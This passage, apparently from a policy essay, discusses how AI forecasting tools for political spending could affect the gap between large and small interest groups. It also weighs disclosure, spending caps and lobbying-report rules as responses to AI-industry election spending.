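Some evidence suggests that larger organizations are ahead in using AI. In its 2026 member survey, the AAPC found that larger consulting firms were the first to adopt more advanced uses of AI than chatbots. Larger organizations also start with far more money. In Kang's data, the oil and gas coalition spent $161 million on lobbying over two years, while the renewable energy coalition spent $30 million.

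AI could also narrow the gap by making forecasting cheap enough for groups that could never afford consultants. If the 20% tool cost $500, the charity would gain $19,500. If the industry group already had equally good consultants, the tool wouldn't make its spending more effective, and its advantage over the charity would fall from 500 to 1 to about 417 to 1. That would help the charity but rarely change who wins.

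Small groups may gain more from learning about opportunities they have missed than from improving their existing spending. For example, a cheap AI system that checked every committee assignment could have alerted the universities that never lobbied their own appropriators. If Kang is right about diminishing returns, each dollar also does the most for groups that spend little. This evidence shows that small organizations miss opportunities, but it doesn't show that AI forecasts have helped any of them. Many also lack the contacts they would need to lobby successfully.

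Even a large political budget can be a small share of a company's revenue. Bombardini and Trebbi found that S&P 500 companies' spending on influence, including lobbying, contributions and politically motivated charity, averaged about 0.05% of revenue in 2015–16. Elon Musk spent about $288 million on the 2024 election, roughly 0.25% of the revenue of Tesla and SpaceX. If companies became confident that AI had found good political investments, most could afford to spend several times as much, which few charities could do.

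### Proposed rules

The Campaign Legal Center has responded to the AI industry's spending by calling for more transparency about who funds election groups, stricter and better-enforced rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Its main argument is that a few AI companies, executives and investors, who gave more than $180 million to industry-linked groups before the midterms, are drowning out everyone else on a question that affects the whole country.

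Disclosure has the strongest case, because voters can't react to a funder they don't know about. It would also reduce any one planner's advantage, since rivals would see that planner's choices sooner. The usual objection is that disclosure exposes donors to harassment and boycotts. On similar grounds, the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the NAACP, a civil rights group, did not have to give Alabama officials its membership list. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to tell the state who their major donors were. But in *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that let corporations spend freely on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election ads. Supporters of disclosure can call Brockman's withdrawal accountability, while opponents can call it intimidation.

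A disclosure rule that covered only super PACs would probably also move some spending to non-profit groups that don't name their donors.

Spending limits would make an AI planner less valuable, because a forecast is worth more when it guides a larger budget. But the Supreme Court treats independent election spending as protected speech, so a general cap would need a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Court. The Court loosened the rules further in June 2026. Caps can also protect incumbents, because challengers need money to become known. It is also unclear how much caps would change policy. State limits made little difference to the insurers that Fouirnaies and Fowler studied, though those limits covered contributions to candidates, which are much smaller than super PAC spending.

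Rules on AI in campaigns would mostly not affect planners. A majority of the consultants in the AAPC's survey support more regulation of AI, but they disagree about whether government or the industry should write it. Their concerns center on deepfakes and misinformation, which a planner that only decides where to send money doesn't produce.

More detailed lobbying reports would have the most mixed effect. If companies had to report what they spent on each bill and which side they took, researchers could count how often lobbies oppose each other and estimate returns without guessing how a quarter's spending was split among bills. But AI planners could learn from the same records.
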